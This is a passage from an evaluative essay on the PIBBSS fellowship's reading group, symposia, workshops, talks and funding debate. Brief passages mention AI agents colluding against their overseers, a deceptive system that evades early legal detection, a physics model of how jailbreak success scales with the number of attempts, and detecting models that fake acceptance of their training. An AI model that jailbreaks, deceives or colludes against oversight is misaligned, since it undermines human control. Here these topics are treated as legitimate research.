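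These results are weak evidence about the reading group itself, because it was only one part of the fellowship and the lessons continued after the reading ended. The first retreat included introductions to instrumental convergence and to misalignment from the viewpoint of systems theory, and lectures on information theory and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Fellows were still trying to clarify "consequentialist cognition" in informal discussions at the retreats, so six weeks of reading had evidently not settled the meaning of this central term. That may be a good sign in a group of researchers, but members of the public who took only the online course had no retreat where they could continue the discussion.

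The organisers planned to close the gap in later fellows' knowledge of machine learning with lessons on algorithms and interpretability, and better teaching of information theory and reinforcement learning. The public group received only the extra optional readings, which people without a technical background were probably most likely to skip.

By its January 2025 appeal, PIBBSS was instead pairing senior theorists with experienced machine-learning engineers. This is probably a better use of a professor's time than a beginner's course, but it costs far more per person than a reading group. The course that Iliad developed from its pilot with PIBBSS is much more technical, with topics such as learning theory. It requires a month in London, and its usual audience is mathematicians and physicists, whereas TJ wrote the reading group's curriculum for philosophers and biologists.

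### The group after January 2024

When a reader asked about later rounds in autumn 2023, PIBBSS replied that it hoped to run about three a year and that the next might start in February or March 2024, but said these were only estimates. No announcement of a third public round is easy to find. The January 2025 appeal still listed the reading group among the organisation's activities, and its most ambitious budget, $5.1 million over two years, allowed for five groups a year. The appeal gave no attendance figures or dates for past rounds, so it shows that the organisers wanted to continue but not that they had.

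It is also uncertain whether the fellowship used the curriculum in later years. According to PrincInt's review of the 2023 programme, that year's 18 fellows took part in reading groups that TJ had developed, and the organisers brought in outside help to run them. PIBBSS's review of the 2024 fellowship mentions no reading group among the programme's main elements, and PIBBSS (2026) does not mention one in its call for the Cape Town fellowship. Both descriptions are short, and fellows may still receive readings before they arrive.

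If the public group did stop, it may not have been for lack of interest. A separate eight-week group on philosophy and AI safety received more than 100 applications within a few days, according to *Join our AI Safety Philosophy reading group*. The applicants included professors and postdoctoral researchers, the level of experience that PIBBSS seeks in its fellows. That group has no apparent connection with PIBBSS, though, and it covers consciousness and metaethics as well as agency, alignment and power.

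## Symposia, workshops and the research network around them

After the 2022 fellowship, PIBBSS mainly regretted that fellows had published too little of what they had learned. In 2023 it asked that year's fellows for three progress reports and ended the programme with a symposium, so they had to explain their projects to the public by a fixed date.

PIBBSS (2023) planned the first symposium as four evenings online. Each fellow had 30 minutes to present and answer questions. After the last talk, every speaker moved to a separate breakout room, where visitors could continue the discussion for up to an hour. One registration link gave access to all the sessions, and people could come for a single talk. PIBBSS recorded most of the talks for YouTube, leaving out those it lacked permission to post.

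| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 19–22 September | 10–13 September |
| Talks listed | 15 | 13 |
| Time between the starts of talks | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Talks on language models or on how neural networks learn and work | about 4 | 8 or 9 |
| Visitors | about 170 | no published figure |

The topics fellows worked on changed a lot between 2023 and 2024, though the count is rough because it relies on titles and short project descriptions. In 2023, fellows spoke about social norms, decision theory, the misuse of AI and the nature of agency. In 2024, most fellows were studying present-day systems.

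PIBBSS (2024) called that year's fellowship the second in its invitation to the 2024 symposium. The fellowship was actually the third, though the symposium was the second. PIBBSS probably reused the previous year's text, since the invitation again promised talks on legal tools and the 2024 programme had none.

PIBBSS invited fellowship applications in 2025 and 2026 and may well have held a symposium, but no programme from either year is easy to find. In January 2026, PrincInt was hiring an operations specialist to spend about 60% of their time planning events.

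### What became of three talks

Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, spoke in 2023 about tort law, which lets people sue those who harm them. Victims usually have to show that the other side was careless. According to Ammann and Nešić's summary, Weil's published paper proposes strict liability for advanced AI, under which developers pay for harm even if they were careful. It also proposes punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. Both are meant to make developers bear the cost of the risks they create, especially risks that no insurer could cover.

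No company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, and afterwards there might be no court to order payment, so the threat of a lawsuit does too little to deter companies from taking such risks. Punitive damages in smaller cases could make up the difference. Suppose an AI system causes a $10 million accident of a kind that has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a $100 billion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million, so a court could add that amount in punitive damages and order the developer to pay $110 million in total.

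Liability spares regulators from having to know which precautions work, because it gives developers a reason to find out. But a court would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. The scheme also works only if dangerous systems cause smaller accidents first, and a deceptive system of the kind the reading group discussed would give courts no early case to judge.

Weil's project is a legal argument, so it has no experimental result, but it shows that law, a field PIBBSS found hard to recruit from, can contribute directly. AI developers are companies, and lawyers already know how liability affects companies, so Weil did not need to work out what in a neural network corresponds to a legal concept.

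Matthew Clarke presented the work on uneven combinations of features in a 2024 talk. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Ideally each feature stands for something recognisable, such as French text or a day of the week. Two independent features that were each active on 1% of words would both be active on about one word in 10,000. PIBBSS describes the actual pattern as "heavy-tailed", meaning that some combinations occur far more often than is typical. *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, a longer write-up that appears to be Clarke's, is among the December 2024 posts in LessWrong's *PIBBSS* index.

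Some of this is unsurprising, because words and subjects occur together in ordinary text. The finding still matters for method because researchers often study features one at a time. If several features jointly represent one thing, a researcher who switches off only one may misjudge what that feature does. Jonas and Körding's experiments on the computer chip raise a similar concern about disabling single parts.

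Aron Vallinder, another 2024 fellow, studied indirect reciprocity among language models. In indirect reciprocity, people help someone because of that person's reputation for helping others. This allows strangers to cooperate even if they never meet again, as long as they can learn how the other has behaved. In cultural evolution, successful behaviour spreads because people copy it, without any change in their genes. Language models could copy each other too, since one model can read a strategy that another has written.

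According to PIBBSS, Vallinder showed that researchers can usefully apply ideas from cultural evolution to AI systems. AAMAS, a conference on systems of many interacting agents, accepted the work as an extended abstract, which is shorter than a full paper. The result is modest, but it partly addresses Ammann's doubt about whether studying animal and human groups could lead to informative experiments on AI. It doesn't settle whether cooperation among AI agents is good for people. Agents that reliably help each other may waste less effort on conflict, but may also find it easier to work together against their overseers.

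### Workshops and a hackathon

The symposium presents fellows' work to the public, while the workshops are for specialists who might collaborate. In its review of the 2022 fellowship, PIBBSS proposed workshops on specific combinations of fields, to test a line of research or to give people from one discipline a place to meet. PIBBSS's role in the workshops that followed varied considerably.

| Event | Date | PIBBSS's part |
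|---|---|---|
| AI alignment workshop at the artificial life conference | July 2023 | Co-organiser by its own account; the conference did not name it |
| Agent foundations workshop | By February 2024 | Co-organiser by its own account |
| Computational mechanics hackathon | June 2024 | Supporter or co-organiser |
| Statistical physics and AI safety | October 2025 | Organiser |
| Statistical physics and interpretability | April 2026 | Organiser |

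Artificial life researchers study living processes by trying to recreate them in software, robots or chemicals. Like alignment researchers, they ask what makes something autonomous or goal-directed. A workshop called "Values in the machine" introduced them to alignment at the field's 2023 conference in Sapporo, Japan. The conference credited Simon McGregor, Rory Greig and Chris Buckley as organisers (ALIFE 2023, *Workshops*, 2023). Greig announced talks and a panel discussion, which people could also join online. PIBBSS had reported earlier that one of its 2022 fellows was organising the workshop, and Ammann and Nešić later described it as co-organised by PIBBSS and led partly by alumni. PIBBSS may therefore have contributed mainly through a former fellow.

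In *AI Would Be a Lot Less Alarming If We Understood Agents* (2023), Wentworth describes speaking at the Sapporo conference, hoping to draw its researchers into alignment problems. After forum readers asked about a recording, PIBBSS arranged for Wentworth to repeat the talk in its speaker series that December. Emily Dardaman, who attended the conference, complained in *Controlling Creations* (2023) that researchers were "racing to evolve a super-life" while hardly discussing how to keep it safe. Dardaman also called PIBBSS "a great connection point for the field". This is one of the few comments on PIBBSS from outside its own circle, though it is one person's view and concerns the organisation as a whole.

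Much less is known about the agent foundations workshop. Ammann and Nešić report that several alumni were invited and that the workshop left a sense that the field had "both broadened and deepened", but they give no programme or results.

The hackathon, a short competition in which teams build projects, explored Adam Shai's work on what transformers represent. In *Computational Mechanics Hackathon* (2024), Shai offered teams cash prizes and help with their projects, and thanked PIBBSS, Simplex and Apart for their support. Lu and Bowman (2024) call PIBBSS and Simplex the organisers in *Unsupervised Recovery of Hidden Markov Models from Transformers with Evolutionary Algorithms*.

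Lu and Bowman's project, which won first prize, concerned hidden Markov models. These are processes whose changing state cannot be observed directly but can be inferred, as someone in a windowless office might guess the weather from whether colleagues arrive with umbrellas. Shai and colleagues had trained their transformers on hidden Markov models they already knew. Lu and Bowman tried to recover the process from the network alone, using an algorithm that repeatedly varies its candidate answers and keeps the better ones. Such a method would be valuable if it worked on large language models, because nobody has a complete description of the process that generates human text.

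### Physicists and interpretability

The most recent workshop, PrincInt's *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability*, is also the best documented. PrincInt invited physicists, computer scientists, neuroscientists and AI safety researchers to attend free for five days in April 2026 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Statistical physics explains how large numbers of small parts produce regular behaviour overall. It can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and the organisers hope it can do something similar for neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers.

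Some of the talks already applied physics to safety problems. Indranil Halder studied jailbreaks, which are attempts to make an AI system break its rules. Halder used a model of a spin glass, a magnet whose atoms pull each other in conflicting directions, to derive how the success rate of these attacks rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. Gaia Grosso presented a method from particle physics for finding rare signals without knowing in advance what they look like. The aim is to search a language model's internal activity for unusual states, including signs that the model is only pretending to accept its training.

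*A Workshop Retrospective* (2026), written by the organiser, reports that many participants had only a partial idea of what AI safety research involves, that the schedule felt too full, and that many discussion sessions turned into lectures. The organiser accepted the blame for leaving people's roles unclear and planned far fewer talks for the next workshop, in Europe or Britain in autumn 2026. Many attendees said they wanted to collaborate or move into the area. This is encouraging, but they said it at the end of an enjoyable week, and joint papers a year later would be much better evidence of the workshop's effect.

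Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is one participant whose connection lasted. He was a fellow in 2024, spoke at that year's symposium and led a discussion at the workshop 19 months later.

### Kidd's assessment and Ammann's reply

Ryan Kidd of MATS, another programme that pairs new researchers with AI safety mentors, wrote the most detailed assessment by someone outside PIBBSS. *Why I Funded PIBBSS* (Kidd, 2024) explains a gift of $25,000, the smallest amount the project would accept. Kidd values PIBBSS mainly for supporting basic research that other institutions neglect. Much of this research will probably lead nowhere, but some of it could be critical if the usual methods fail or AI capabilities improve very suddenly.

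Kidd also thinks the field needs "Connectors", people who link exploratory theory to experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. Connectors may need 12 to 24 months to develop, while MATS lasts ten weeks with an optional extension. PIBBSS's fellowship lasts three months, so this argument supports its longer affiliate programme better than the fellowship. As evidence that PIBBSS can help experienced academics change fields, Kidd named Shai, Weil and Martín Soto, a 2023 fellow who worked on decision theory.

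A commenter objected that good basic research might still go unused. If AI improves gradually, companies will prefer easier methods that depend on gradual progress, and they may keep using them even if progress suddenly speeds up. Basic research would then help only if it gave a convincing warning in time or produced methods good enough to replace the easier ones. This objection seems serious, though it only lowers the expected value of such research.

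Kidd's main worry was that PIBBSS might be giving up unusual ideas in favour of mainstream interpretability. Kidd had not examined how PIBBSS selects applicants and urged it to publish its process. Kidd also admitted to not really knowing how to evaluate speculative basic research and preferring to rely on experts, including those at PIBBSS. The gift therefore reflects a well-informed colleague's trust more than an independent judgement of the research.

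Ammann, who by then sat on the board but no longer ran PIBBSS, replied that she had not been entirely happy with the research from its first two years. She had seen attractive theories come to nothing because, without experiments, nobody had to make them precise. She still wanted PIBBSS to start from theory but test it regularly against real systems. She favoured giving about 10–15% of the fellowship to experimental machine learning and would start to worry above 20%. She thought PIBBSS was most useful for ideas too immature for other programmes, which it could develop until they had enough evidence to attract wider discussion. She gave Shai's work as an example, though she acknowledged it was already fairly mature when PIBBSS began supporting it.

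Both want unusual ideas, and Ammann mainly adds that somebody should test them, so the two disagree less than it first appears. Whether PIBBSS has kept to her limit depends on what counts as experimental machine learning. More than half of the talks at the 2024 symposium dealt with present-day AI, but some were theoretical, and Vallinder's talk applied an idea from the study of human culture. The physics workshops suggest that Kidd was right about the move towards interpretability, though their approach to it is hardly mainstream.

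Clem von Stengel, who led the 2024 fellowship, agreed with Kidd that PIBBSS was not very good at explaining publicly how it chooses people and research. Without that information, it is hard to tell how much PIBBSS improves its fellows and how much it picks people who would have done well anyway.

### What made the network grow

PIBBSS's fellows and mentors formed new working relationships. PIBBSS counted three to five long-term collaborations from the 2022 fellowship. In the 2023 survey, one fellow reported serious research collaborations with five people and engineering work with two, and said none of these would have happened without PIBBSS. The fellow estimated having about ten new actual or potential collaborators and about 30 new people to approach with research questions. The organisers chose to publish this one anonymous answer, so it can't be assumed to represent all 18 fellows.

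Mentors also benefited. One said their university had plenty of smart people but "almost none of them do AI alignment". Another valued working with someone from a different institution. In 2022, eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey considered the fellowship at least as good a use of their time as the alternative. In 2024, six of eight rated the outcome seven out of ten or higher.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the fellowship rather than the public events. Fellows had a mentor, money and three months to work together, and in 2023 they spent six weeks in the same office in Prague. Ammann and Nešić believe this period contributed significantly to the research and to fellows' motivation. One mentor named a week's visit to Prague as a main source of value. In 2022, PIBBSS credited mainly the retreats with bringing researchers together and, to a lesser extent, the talks and online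 chat.

In 2024, PIBBSS kept the fellowship's symposium but cut the retreat that usually came just before it, to save money. Afterwards it found that a proper ending mattered more than it had expected, and listed better cohesion among the fellows as something to improve. Four days of online talks apparently did not replace a few days together in person. The fellowship's move that year to a large shared office in London may also have affected cohesion, since fellows may have spent more time with people from outside the group.

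Comparing one year with another is difficult because several things changed at once. In 2023, PIBBSS introduced the symposium, the progress reports and the shared residency, and its fellows had on average about three more years of research experience than those of 2022. The organisers were much happier with the 2023 results, but it is impossible to tell from this how much the symposium contributed. AI safety was also growing as a field, so some of these people would probably have met anyway.

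The 2023 symposium reached people beyond the programme. It had about 170 visitors, and even if that figure includes all 18 fellows, all 11 mentors and both organisers, nearly 140 others came. The size of the audiences can't be worked out from this total. If each visitor attended two of the 15 talks, the average audience was about 23; if each attended five, it was about 57. The total also doesn't measure how many visitors were new to the field, or whether any of them did something differently afterwards. A small talk that starts a good collaboration may achieve more than a large one whose audience already agrees with the speaker.

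Testimonials have a different weakness, because organisers choose which ones to publish and people who gained little rarely write them. Principles of Intelligence quoted six former fellows on its home page in early 2026. Weil credited the organisation with "my start in AI safety", which is strong evidence about Weil's own career, but none of the six mentioned a symposium or a public talk. On the same page, the organisation counted 73 alumni as "placed" in government, AI safety laboratories and universities, but some, including Weil and Liokumovich, already had university posts when they became fellows.

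PIBBSS could easily learn more about the effects of its public events. It could ask every new fellow, mentor and workshop participant how they first encountered it, and ask symposium attendees six months later whether they had read, written or begun anything because of a talk. If a workshop had more suitable applicants than places, the organisers could choose among them by lottery and, a year later, compare the work of those admitted with that of those turned away.
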